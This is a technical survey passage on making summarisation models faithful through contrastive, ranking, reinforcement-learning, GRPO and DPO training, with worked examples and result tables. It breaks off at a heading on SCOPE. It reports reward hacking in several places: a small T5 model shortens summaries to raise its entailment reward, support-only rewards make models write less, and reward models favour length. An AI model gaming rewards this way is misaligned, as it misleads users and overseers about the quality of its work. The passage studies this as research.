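Training used only two correct summaries and two negative examples per document. Four was the most that would fit on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, even with one document at a time and half-precision numbers. Processing documents one after another and adding up the results, the usual way to save memory, doesn't help because the loss compares all four summaries of a document, so the processor has to hold intermediate results for all of them at once. Adams and colleagues tried nine strategies for choosing the four from the six correct summaries and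 60 negative examples, which allow 26,550 combinations.

The faithfulness score combines three automatic measures that compare a summary with its source. The relevance score combines ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the summary and the reference. On both scales, 0 is the average for the likelihood-trained model and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The table gives averages over the three collections.

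| Strategy | Correct summaries | Negative examples | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Least likely under the model | Most likely under the model | +0.179 | -0.050 |
| Low diversity | Most alike in wording | Most alike in wording | +0.170 | -0.041 |
| Small margin | Least faithful | Most faithful | +0.149 | -0.074 |
| Copying gap | Copy the most | Copy the least | +0.131 | +0.017 |
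| Random | Random | Random | +0.128 | -0.104 |
| Average quality | Middling faithfulness | Middling faithfulness | +0.122 | -0.116 |
| High diversity | Least alike in wording | Least alike in wording | +0.121 | -0.058 |
| Large margin | Most faithful | Least faithful | +0.114 | -0.166 |
| Easy | Most likely under the model | Least likely under the model | +0.083 | -0.013 |
| Average | | | +0.133 | -0.067 |

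Every strategy raised faithfulness and all but one lowered relevance, but the changes were small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.133 moves a typical summary from the median to about the 55th percentile of the original scores.

### Hard and easy negatives

The hard strategy did best, and the easy strategy raised faithfulness less than half as much, probably because a model learns little from a negative example it would never generate.

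In the warehouse example, the model gave the correct summary A a log-probability of -6.0 and summary B, which has the wrong city, -5.5. Suppose another negative example ends in "banana" instead of a city and has a log-probability of -16. The model is already about 36,000 times less likely to write this summary than B, and ruling it out completely would still leave B more likely than A. A pairwise ranking loss with a margin of 1 would already be zero for A and the "banana" summary. A contrastive loss works on representations, so it might still be above zero, but the model could lower it by learning to distinguish cities from fruit. The model has to keep track of which city had the fire to separate "Leeds" from "Bradford", because both appear in the article.

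The results for the margin fit this explanation. Faithfulness rose more when the negative examples were nearly as faithful as the correct summaries than when the gap was as large as possible. The result for the copying gap is more surprising. Training on correct summaries that copy a lot and negative examples that copy little gave only average results, even though measures of faithfulness tend to favour copied text. Adams and colleagues suggest that negative examples with more copying may be better, since the model is more likely to write them.

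The advantage of hard sets was not consistent across datasets, however. On the chemical papers, hard sets raised faithfulness by 0.215, while easy sets raised it by only 0.002. On the biomedical papers, the gains were 0.147 and 0.071, but choosing sets at random did better than either, at 0.165. On the clinical notes, there was almost no difference (0.174 and 0.177). The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

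Adams and colleagues say they identified trends, not causes, because choosing summaries for one property also changes others. For example, the hard strategy changes which correct summaries are chosen as well as which negative ones, and negative examples that the model finds likely are probably less damaged.

Hard comparisons may also suit only some losses. In a second set of experiments, Adams and colleagues used BRIO's ranking loss to improve relevance, with candidates from two summarisers. Training worked better when the model's ordering of the candidates already agreed fairly well with their relevance scores. They suggest that a ranking loss changes the probabilities of summaries directly, so a strong disagreement between the ordering and the scores may push the model too far from what it learned by maximum likelihood.

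### What the chemists found

Chemists then compared three models on 25 papers from the chemical test set. They read each paper, marked the errors in the three generated abstracts, and ranked the abstracts by relevance from 1 (best) to 3.

| Training | Intrinsic errors per abstract | Extrinsic errors per abstract | Total | Average relevance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
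| Contrastive loss, hard sets | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| Ranking loss for relevance | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 1.85 |

Contrastive training removed about two-fifths of the errors, including both intrinsic and extrinsic errors. This looks like a much larger improvement than the automatic score's gain of a fraction of a standard deviation. The average relevance rank worsened by 0.08, or about two places in total over 25 papers, which is too little to show a real loss. The automatic relevance score fell by 0.233 for the same strategy on the chemical papers, so it may exaggerate how much relevance readers lose.

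The evaluation has weaknesses apart from its size. The chemists were four of the paper's authors, although they saw the abstracts in random order. The sample is 25 papers in the main text but 50 in an appendix.

Length is a bigger problem. In the one example Adams and colleagues print, the abstract from the contrastive model is about half as long as the one from the likelihood-trained model, and they note that its brevity keeps the number of errors down. Their faithfulness score also correlated strongly and negatively with length (-0.75). They counted errors per abstract, not per sentence, so it is unclear how much of the drop in errors from 3.24 to 1.90 came from shorter abstracts.

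### Making the two goals agree

Part of the loss in relevance comes from how the summaries were made. A negative example with a few wrong names keeps most of the reference's wording, whereas a paraphrase changes it, so GPT-3's paraphrases had lower relevance scores than the negative examples. Because training favoured the paraphrases, some of the measured loss may reflect a change in wording rather than content.

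With the ranking loss, Adams and colleagues also tried to avoid this conflict by choosing, from 20 candidates, the four whose order by relevance agreed best with their order by faithfulness. The model is then seldom trained to rank a less faithful summary higher because it resembles the reference more. EFactSum uses the same idea, picking candidates by FactCC and ROUGE together.

Compared with maximum-likelihood training, this strategy raised relevance by 0.049 and faithfulness by 0.151. The other strategies for the ranking loss raised relevance by 0.094 on average, but faithfulness by only 0.022. Aligning the two goals therefore gave up about half of the gain in relevance for a larger gain in faithfulness.

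Faithfulness rose by 0.325 on the clinical notes but only 0.025 on the biomedical papers. Choosing the four shortest candidates did nearly as well, raising relevance by 0.085 and faithfulness by 0.106, so shorter summaries may also explain part of the aligned strategy's success.

### Why the clinical notes gained most

Contrastive training raised faithfulness by 0.237 on the clinical notes, compared with 0.072 on the chemical papers and 0.089 on the biomedical ones. The clinical references are also by far the noisiest. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), which introduced the clinical dataset, reports that only 60% of the medical terms in the references occur in the notes, and classifies only 41% of the reference sentences as supported. Some of the relevant notes are missing from the records. PRIMERA's input was also limited to 4,096 tokens of each source, while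 the clinical sources average 8,175, so the input left out the evidence for some statements that the notes do support.

A model that has learned from such references to add unsupported details has more to unlearn, which would explain the larger gain. Adams and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because their contrastive loss also treats the noisy references as correct.

Another reason for caution is that the largest gain occurred on the clinical data, where at least one of the three measures in the faithfulness score was worst at detecting errors. That measure, a classifier trained on scientific claims, gave the clinical references and the deliberately damaged copies the same average score, 0.52. On the chemical papers, it averaged 0.76 for the references and 0.65 for the copies with the most swaps.

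A later experiment shows more directly how much of the problem lies in the references. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two final-year medical students mark the hallucinations in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. The researchers then removed or replaced the marked passages by hand and fine-tuned Llama 2 by maximum likelihood on either the original or the cleaned summaries.

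On 20 new cases, the model trained on the cleaned summaries made 1.55 hallucinations per summary, compared with 2.60 for the other model. It missed about as many key facts (3.73 and 3.77), and its summaries were about as long. The sample is small and the counts varied widely between summaries. Even so, training on cleaned summaries reduced hallucinations by about 40% without changing the loss function. Maximum-likelihood training can evidently do much better than its results on noisy data suggest, though other methods could still reduce the remaining errors.

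### Choosing negatives after 2023

Most later studies of this question use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected summary. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes DPO as essentially calibration, with human preferences in place of a ranking by some measure. The choice of negative examples matters in much the same way for both.

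One early result seems to contradict the advice to use hard negatives. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts. The preferred summary in each pair came from beam search, and the rejected one came from random sampling at a setting that produces near-nonsense. Training on these pairs raised AlignScore, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 89.2 to 91.6. When the rejected summary instead came from always choosing the most likely next word, which gives text much closer to the beam search output, AlignScore fell to 52.0 and the model could barely summarise.

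Choi and colleagues blame the similarity of the two summaries. But they had assumed that beam search always gives the more faithful summary, which is true only on average and often wrong when the two summaries are nearly the same. Their nonsense pairs taught the model little, whichever summary it was trained to prefer. Training it to prefer the nonsense lowered AlignScore only to 87.6.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) separated similarity from labelling. They scored both summaries in each pair with two automatic faithfulness measures and kept the pair only if both measures ranked the same summary as more faithful. The table shows BART's AlignScore on XSum, which was 61.9 after maximum-likelihood training.

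| Beam search output paired with | Similarity of the pair | Beam search output always preferred | Two measures choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best beam search output | 94% | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Likeliest word at each step | 83% | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sample | 35% | 66.4 | 72.0 |

With better labels, the similar pairs became the most useful, which supports using hard negatives if the labels are accurate enough. Discarding the pairs on which the measures disagreed was important, since AlignScore reached only 78.5 without it. GPT-J, however, did better with the pairs in the second row than with those in the first, so very high similarity was not always best.

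Relevance fell here too, with BART's ROUGE-L score dropping from 36.4 to 33.9. When Ye and colleagues had a version of ChatGPT compare summaries for overall quality, it preferred those from the model without the new training in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The summaries it preferred tended to contain more detail.

A model's own mistakes are a natural source of hard negatives. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, the rejected summary is the model's first draft, and the preferred one is its revision after a detector flagged unsupported content. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the summaries before this training and 15 after it. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. The detector compares the medical concepts in the summary with those in the source, so it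 can detect an invented operation more easily than a false statement about a real one.

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) and *SCOPE* (2025) both report that when programs damage references instead, the amount of damage matters. Lakara and colleagues also tested whether more negative examples help, which is relevant to the memory limit. With a model of half a billion parameters, one rejected summary per document gave a faithfulness score of 0.77, and three gave 0.73 or 0.74. The extra summaries were more heavily damaged, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples, but it suggests that a few well-chosen ones can be enough.

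Choosing pairs more carefully may also prevent a model from becoming faithful by saying less. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 write eight summaries of the same hospital records. A second model checked each claim against the records. The preferred summary in a pair had to be better supported, but the two could differ by at most six claims. The selection also penalised repetition.

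According to GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the pairs, the share of claims that the records contradicted fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, and the number of supported claims per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6. Fine-tuning by maximum likelihood on the preferred summaries alone lowered the share of contradicted claims only to 10.0%, so most of the improvement depended on the comparison with worse summaries. Two researchers also judged pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them. In 100 judgements, they favoured the trained model over the original by 56 to 18 on faithfulness and by 47 to 20 on keeping important information.

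To test the controls, Liu and colleagues trained each version three times. Without the controls on coverage and repetition, the share of contradicted claims was 8.6% instead of 7.4%, and the summaries contained fewer supported claims and repeated themselves about five times as much. With randomly chosen pairs, the share was 10.2%. The benefit was much smaller on 1,000 patients from a newer version of the database, where the share of contradicted claims, measured with GPT-4o, fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. The number of claims per summary stayed almost the same.

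## 2023: rewarding summaries that their source entails

Most contrastive and ranking methods train on summaries collected automatically before training began. Reinforcement learning uses new summaries throughout training, so the model can learn from its current mistakes. In 2017 Paulus and colleagues used it with ROUGE, which ignores the source, as the reward. In 2023 Roit and colleagues used an entailment score instead and called the method Reinforcement Learning with Entailment Feedback (RLEF).

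### How RLEF works

RLEF starts from a T5 model that has already learned to summarise by maximum likelihood. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a summary of a training document, picking each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. An entailment classifier estimates the probability that the summary follows from the document.
3. A program works out the reward, which combines this estimate with a penalty for drifting away from the likelihood-trained model.
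4. An update called a policy gradient makes the summary more likely if its reward was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse.

The reward for a summary *y* of a document *x* is

$$R(y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P_{\text{ent}}(y, x) \;-\; \alpha\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ML}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *P*_ent is the classifier's estimate, *p* is the current model's probability for the summary, and *p*_ML is the likelihood-trained model's. α weights the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might learn to produce summaries that score well with the classifier but are useless to a reader. The formula contains no reference summary, so the unsupported details in XSum's references can affect this stage only through the likelihood-trained model.

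In the warehouse example, suppose the classifier gives summary A a probability of 0.9 and summary B, which has the wrong city, 0.05. With α at 0.1, the entailment part of the reward is 0.9 × log 0.9 = -0.095 for A and 0.9 × log 0.05 = -2.696 for B, a gap of 2.60. The penalty is zero at first because the model has not changed yet. RLEF trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each summary's actual reward with that prediction. If A and B were the only possible summaries, the average reward at the start would be -1.71. A's reward is 1.62 above this average and B's is 0.98 below it, so training makes A more probable and B less probable.

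The classifier scores only finished summaries, so its score does not show which word is wrong. But the second network updates its prediction after every word. If its predictions are accurate, they drop when "Bradford" appears, and most of the correction applies to that word.

The penalty grows as the model changes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used the same kind of penalty, gives a formula for the result of such training at its optimum. For RLEF, the formula multiplies each summary's original probability by *P*_ent to the power (1-α)/α and then rescales the results. With α at 0.1, the power is 9, and A, which was originally less likely than B, would become about 120 billion times as likely as B. With α at 0.2, the power is 4 and the ratio is about 64,000. Real training stops long before this point, but the penalty does little to preserve an error that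 the classifier can detect.

Training takes a lot of compute. One run of the 11-billion-parameter model took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and Roit and colleagues did 24 runs to choose the settings. The classifier also has 11 billion parameters. However, the trained summariser no longer needs beam search, because ordinary sampling works well enough.

### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues trained two versions of the largest model, one with α at 0.1 and one with α at 0.2. The second version also sampled its words less randomly, and both settings kept it closer to the original model.

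They also used the classifier in two methods that keep the maximum-likelihood loss. Filtering removed every training example whose reference the classifier did not count as entailed, which left 60% of the data. The other method used control codes to mark whether the classifier had accepted each article's reference.

| | Entailed | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Words found in the article | Average length (tokens) |
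|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 63.9% | 41.1 | 45.3 | 69% | 21.7 |
| Filtering | 74.5% | 43.0 | 43.8 | 69% | 20.7 |
| Control codes | 71.6% | 43.3 | 45.2 | 70% | 20.9 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 48.4 | 44.8 | 72% | 20.1 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 54.8 | 41.8 | 75% | 17.7 |

RLEF raised the share of entailed summaries from 63.9% to as much as 94.7%, far above filtering and control codes. All three methods used the same classifier, so RLEF's lead must come from how it used the classifier. Filtering and control codes applied it only to the references, once per article, whereas RLEF applied it to the model's own summaries throughout training. RLEF still led with the stronger penalty, when 83.2% of the summaries were entailed and ROUGE-1 was only half a point lower than after maximum-likelihood training.

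The classifier that supplied the reward also scored these summaries, so Q², a question-answering measure not used in training, is a fairer test. Q² rose from 41.1 to 54.8. Increased copying explains little of this gain. A measure of the length of copied passages rose from 0.79 to 0.98, still below CLIFF's 1.21.

Zablotskaia and colleagues' method of calibrating with an entailment score had a similar effect on XSum, though with a much smaller summariser and a different classifier. With a good classifier, a ranking loss may therefore work nearly as well as reinforcement learning.

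### What the human raters found

Eleven trained workers then rated summaries of 100 articles, with three of them rating each summary. They answered yes or no to several questions, including whether the summary was faithful to the article (attribution), captured a main idea of it (salience) and had no inessential details (conciseness).

| | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
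| Maximum likelihood, 11 billion parameters | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtering, 11 billion parameters | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| RLEF, α = 0.2, 11 billion parameters | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| RLEF, α = 0.1, 11 billion parameters | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| RLEF, 220 million parameters | 38.3% | 64.3% | 44.3% |
| CLIFF | 28.3% | 58.3% | 33.3% |

RLEF with the weaker penalty doubled the share of faithful summaries, and the raters also found its summaries more salient and more concise. The reference summaries got the lowest score for attribution. Roit and colleagues give margins of error of about five percentage points, but they calculated these as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. The true margins are probably wider, though not wide enough to explain a 29-point difference. The four-point gain from filtering could be due to chance.

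CLIFF's score of 28.3% is barely above that of maximum likelihood, but this is not a fair test of its contrastive loss, because CLIFF uses BART or PEGASUS, which have a few hundred million parameters, and the raters saw no summaries from the same model without CLIFF. The small version of RLEF, which scored 38.3%, is a closer match, but it too started from a different model.

### How the summaries lost their errors

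Roit and colleagues tracked how the summaries of 200 articles changed during training with the stronger penalty. They inspected 60 cases in which the classifier's decision had flipped, mostly from not entailed to entailed. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had made a detail more general, for example by saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16 it had made a different claim, and in 8 it had replaced one detail, such as a person's name, with another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

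The reward encourages vagueness even where the original summary is faithful. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to "A fire has destroyed a warehouse" and 0.9 to summary A, which adds that it was a furniture warehouse in Leeds. With α at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the vaguer summary relative to A by about 2.4.

The raters' questions hardly penalise such omissions. A summary counts as salient if it keeps a main idea, and one with fewer details is more likely to count as concise. The improvement in both salience and conciseness suggests that the largest model mostly dropped inessential material, but the raters did not measure how much important content remained.

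Roit and colleagues used the same settings to train T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The two larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the smallest cut its summaries to about half the length of the references. This raised its entailment score because a summary with less content is less likely to contain an error. Exploiting a reward this way is called reward hacking.

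Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons why larger models were less prone to uninformative summaries. They may be better at satisfying the reward and the penalty together, and a larger likelihood-trained model may give uninformative summaries a lower probability, which would make the penalty more effective. The settings may also have suited the largest model best. With a different setting, the smallest model's summaries averaged 17.7 tokens. It is unclear whether the small model that people rated produced even shorter summaries.

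### Errors that the classifier accepts

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries from RLEF with the weaker penalty, but the raters' attribution score was 56.6%. Part of the gap arose because raters had to answer no for any slight deviation, and the rest came from errors that the classifier missed.

By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries were unfaithful. Of these, 28 added a small detail, usually a name, number, place or job that the article did not contain. Five contradicted the article and five contained larger inventions. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not give his job. Roit and colleagues accept the title as correct, so the summary was factual on this point but unfaithful.

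Most of the 28 summaries with small additions had passed the classifier. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier draws on facts from its own training, so it may accept a familiar detail that the article never mentions. More training with the same reward would not remove these errors, because the summaries that contain them already score well. Models also learn this kind of extrinsic error from XSum's reference summaries.

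### Rewards from human preferences

Rewards can also come from people's choices between summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labellers picked the best of four summaries, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

The resulting models, which the paper calls "smart copiers", copied whole sentences 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 71% of the time on Reddit posts. Copying made them faithful to the source, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 19 and 8 after maximum-likelihood training. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check.

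Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labellers more closely and collected almost 65,000 comparisons, mostly of summaries of Reddit posts. Their largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, copied slightly less after training with this feedback than after maximum-likelihood training. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the feedback to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times its size.

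Faithfulness was only part of what the labellers judged. Their instructions list accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear, and give more weight to the qualities higher on the list. For a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, four of seven labellers chose a summary that wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses over one that was accurate but missed the point of the post. Ye and colleagues criticise human-preference data more generally, saying that annotators often overlook factual errors even when the instructions mention them.

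Labellers still rated the summaries from this training as more accurate than those from maximum likelihood, though coverage improved more. The reward model could also detect some unfaithful content. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

The reward model's main bias was towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model was less likely than human judges to rate the shorter version higher. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over maximum likelihood. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, too much training against the reward model made people like the summaries less, even as the predicted preference kept rising.

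Roit and colleagues compared RLEF's summaries with the published ones from the 6.7-billion-parameter model. All three models in the table learned from Reddit posts, so the CNN/DailyMail column gives their results on an unfamiliar kind of text.

| | Entailed, Reddit | Q², Reddit | ROUGE-1, Reddit | Average length, Reddit (tokens) | Entailed, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 94.1% | 74.3 | 36.8 | 27.7 | 92.5% |
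| Human preferences | 94.6% | 74.2 | 33.7 | 37.1 | 91.5% |
| RLEF | 99.4% | 77.6 | 36.6 | 26.6 | 95.0% |

Training on human preferences appears to add almost nothing to faithfulness here, but the comparison is imperfect. Roit and colleagues describe the human-preference model as based on T5, whereas Stiennon and colleagues describe a smaller model in the style of GPT-3. The maximum-likelihood row is for an 11-billion-parameter T5, so it does not show how faithful the human-preference model was before preference training. The human-preference model's summaries were also 40% longer than RLEF's, which gave each one more chances to contain an error. The grading again used RLEF's own reward classifier, which gave RLEF an advantage, although Q² produces the same ranking.

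Collecting human preferences also takes more labour than using an existing classifier, as RLEF did. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling, and reinforcement learning for their largest model took about 320 GPU-days.

### Reinforcement learning in current language models

Recent work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not need a second network to predict the reward. The model writes several summaries of the same document, and GRPO compares each summary's reward with the group's average. If three summaries score 7, 8 and 9, training makes the one that scored 9 more likely and the one that scored 7 less likely.

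A language model can now check a summary claim by claim, which makes it easier to reward completeness along with faithfulness. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025), Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o measured precision, the share of a note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall, the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes. The reward was the harmonic mean of the two.

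This reward discourages leaving out content to avoid errors. Before training, the notes had an average precision of 0.84 and recall of 0.65, for a harmonic mean of 0.73. A note with no errors but half that recall would score 0.49. Training raised precision to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the notes became more faithful and more complete. It used about 800 conversations and a single graphics processor.

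The same evaluator supplied the reward and graded the results. When GPT-5 independently judged notes from a second dataset, it counted fewer hallucinations after training, but for factuality it preferred the notes from before and after training about equally often. Jhaveri and colleagues compared their model only with the original Llama, not with one fine-tuned on clinical notes by maximum likelihood.

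Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, used similar rewards for Thai clinical notes. They also rewarded the model for listing the facts in a conversation correctly and ranking them by medical importance before it wrote the note. After training on synthetic conversations, a small Gemma 4 model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on precision and beat it by more than ten points on completeness. Here too, the researchers graded the notes with measures they had used as rewards, though physicians had helped validate those measures.

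Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested what happens without a reward for completeness. They trained two language models to write long answers, half of them based on a supplied document. One reward gave a point only if every sentence was supported by the document or, if there was no document, by reliable general knowledge. Another measured how much of a checklist of important points the answer covered. The table compares these rewards with an equal mixture of the two.

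| Reward | Fully supported answers, 4 billion parameters | Coverage, 4 billion | Claims per answer, 4 billion | Fully supported answers, 8 billion parameters | Coverage, 8 billion | Claims per answer, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
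| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

When the reward measured only support, both models made fewer claims and covered less of the checklist. The incentive to write less is strong because one unsupported sentence loses the whole reward. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence answer passes about 60% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer about 36%. The larger model shortened its answers more than the smaller one, so size alone does not prevent this kind of reward hacking.

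With mixed rewards, the larger model kept nearly all of the improvement in support and covered more than it had before training. The smaller model kept less than a quarter of the improvement.

Rewards that measure only usefulness can fail in the opposite way, by favouring long summaries or invented text. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise an AI agent's history by rewarding summaries from which another model can reconstruct hidden parts of that history. Because this favours long summaries, the reward includes a length penalty. *MaxIM* (2026) considers rewarding summaries that help predict a later outcome. It argues that a model could earn this reward by inventing plausible text that fits the outcome, and adds a term that ties each summary to its source.

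Combining several rewards requires deciding how to weight them. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) adjusts how it combines the rewards during training to balance consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency, and reports better overall scores than ordinary GRPO. Ye and colleagues need no weights, because their preference pairs only require both measures to rank the same summary higher.

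## 2023 to 2026: preference optimisation in large language models

To avoid the computation that reinforcement learning requires, researchers began in 2023 to train large language models directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs only these pairs and a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

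### How DPO turns a reward into a loss

DPO has the same goal as the reinforcement learning in RLEF, which is to raise the average reward without moving far from a starting model. The formula for the best possible result, which the RLEF example applied to an entailment reward, is in general

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ML}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *p*_ML is the starting model, usually one trained by maximum likelihood, *r* is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. *Z(x)* makes the probabilities sum to one, and is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible summary of the document.

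Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ML}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any model therefore has an implied reward, which is high for the summaries that training has made much more likely. To connect this reward to preferences, DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer A to B as σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since *Z(x)* is the same for every summary of a document, it disappears in the subtraction. DPO then looks for the model that makes the recorded preferences most probable, which gives the loss

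$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(A \mid x)}{p_{\text{ML}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(B \mid x)}{p_{\text{ML}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

This is still a form of maximum likelihood, but of the preferences instead of the words.

In the warehouse example, A is the faithful summary and B has the wrong city. Before training, neither probability has changed, so the loss is -log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training raises A's log-probability from -6.0 to -5.0 and lowers B's from -5.5 to -7.5. A's log-probability has then risen by 3.0 relative to B's. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to -log σ(0.3), or 0.554.

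DPO gives each pair a weight that shrinks as A gains on B. The weight starts at 0.5, is 0.43 after this change, and reaches 0.1 only when A has gained about 22 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, the model's text could degenerate. In their experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO's summaries were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not test faithfulness.

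### SLiC-HF and the older ranking losses

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied SLiC's ranking loss, which also compares two summaries, to human preferences. A second term, the maximum-likelihood loss on a target summary with weight λ, keeps the model close to its starting point.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) places DPO and SLiC in one family. If ρ is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred summary, A, relative to that of the rejected summary, B, since training began, DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−βρ)) and SLiC's is max(0, 1 − βρ). Both losses fall as ρ grows, but SLiC's reaches zero when βρ = 1 and stays there, while DPO's only approaches zero.

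SLiC-HF's ranking loss does not involve the starting model, so SLiC-HF treats easy pairs differently from DPO. With a margin of 1, this loss starts at 1.5 for A and B but at zero for A and the summary that ends in "banana". DPO's loss starts at 0.693 for both pairs and initially gives them the same weight. DPO therefore continues to train on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so the choice of pairs matters more.

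Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on Reddit posts, using pairs of summaries that people had compared for Stiennon and colleagues. Training directly on these pairs made the model's summaries longer and longer, perhaps because other models had written the pairs. Training was more stable when the model wrote eight summaries of each post and a ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, ranked them.

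Crowd workers compared summaries of 100 posts. They chose SLiC-HF's summary as the best for 73% of the posts, the reference for 13% and the likelihood-trained model's for 5%. A model trained only to imitate the best of its eight candidates also got 5%, so most of the improvement came from training on comparisons with worse candidates.

Faithfulness changed much less. The workers judged 96.6% of SLiC-HF's summaries factual, compared with 94.9% for the likelihood-trained model, a difference of about five ratings in 300. SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer, averaging 38 words instead of 24. As in earlier work with human preferences, people preferred the new summaries mostly for reasons other than faithfulness.

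### When the faithful summary becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when the faithful summary becomes less likely. Suppose A's log-probability drops from -6.0 to -6.5 while B's drops from -5.5 to -9.0. A has again gained 3.0 on B, so the loss again falls from 0.693 to 0.554. A is now 12 times as likely as B, but less likely than it was before training.

The harm, if any, depends on where the lost probability went. The combined log-probability of the eight words that A and B share may have fallen from -5.0 to -6.4, while the probability of "Leeds" after them rose from 0.37 to 0.90. The model would then usually word the summary differently, but it would have learned which city to name.

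Alternatively, the shared words may have stayed at -5.0 while "Leeds" fell to 0.22 and "Bradford" to 0.02. The remaining 0.76 of the probability would then have gone to other words, possibly including "Sheffield", which the article never mentions. DPO's loss is 0.554 in both cases.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It is benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. The paper reports catastrophic cases even when a model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both the preferred and the rejected responses in test examples became much less likely after DPO. It attributes this largely to how similar the two responses in a pair are.

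That is a drawback for work on hallucination, because the most informative negative example may differ from the correct summary by one name. Opening words that both summaries share cancel out of DPO's loss, so nothing in the loss keeps them likely. SLiC-HF's ranking loss has the same weakness, and it would be zero in this example because A leads B by 2.5. However, SLiC-HF's second term offers some protection, since the drop from -6.0 to -6.5 would add 0.5λ to the loss if A were the target summary.

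### SCOPE: errors from a model that cannot see the source

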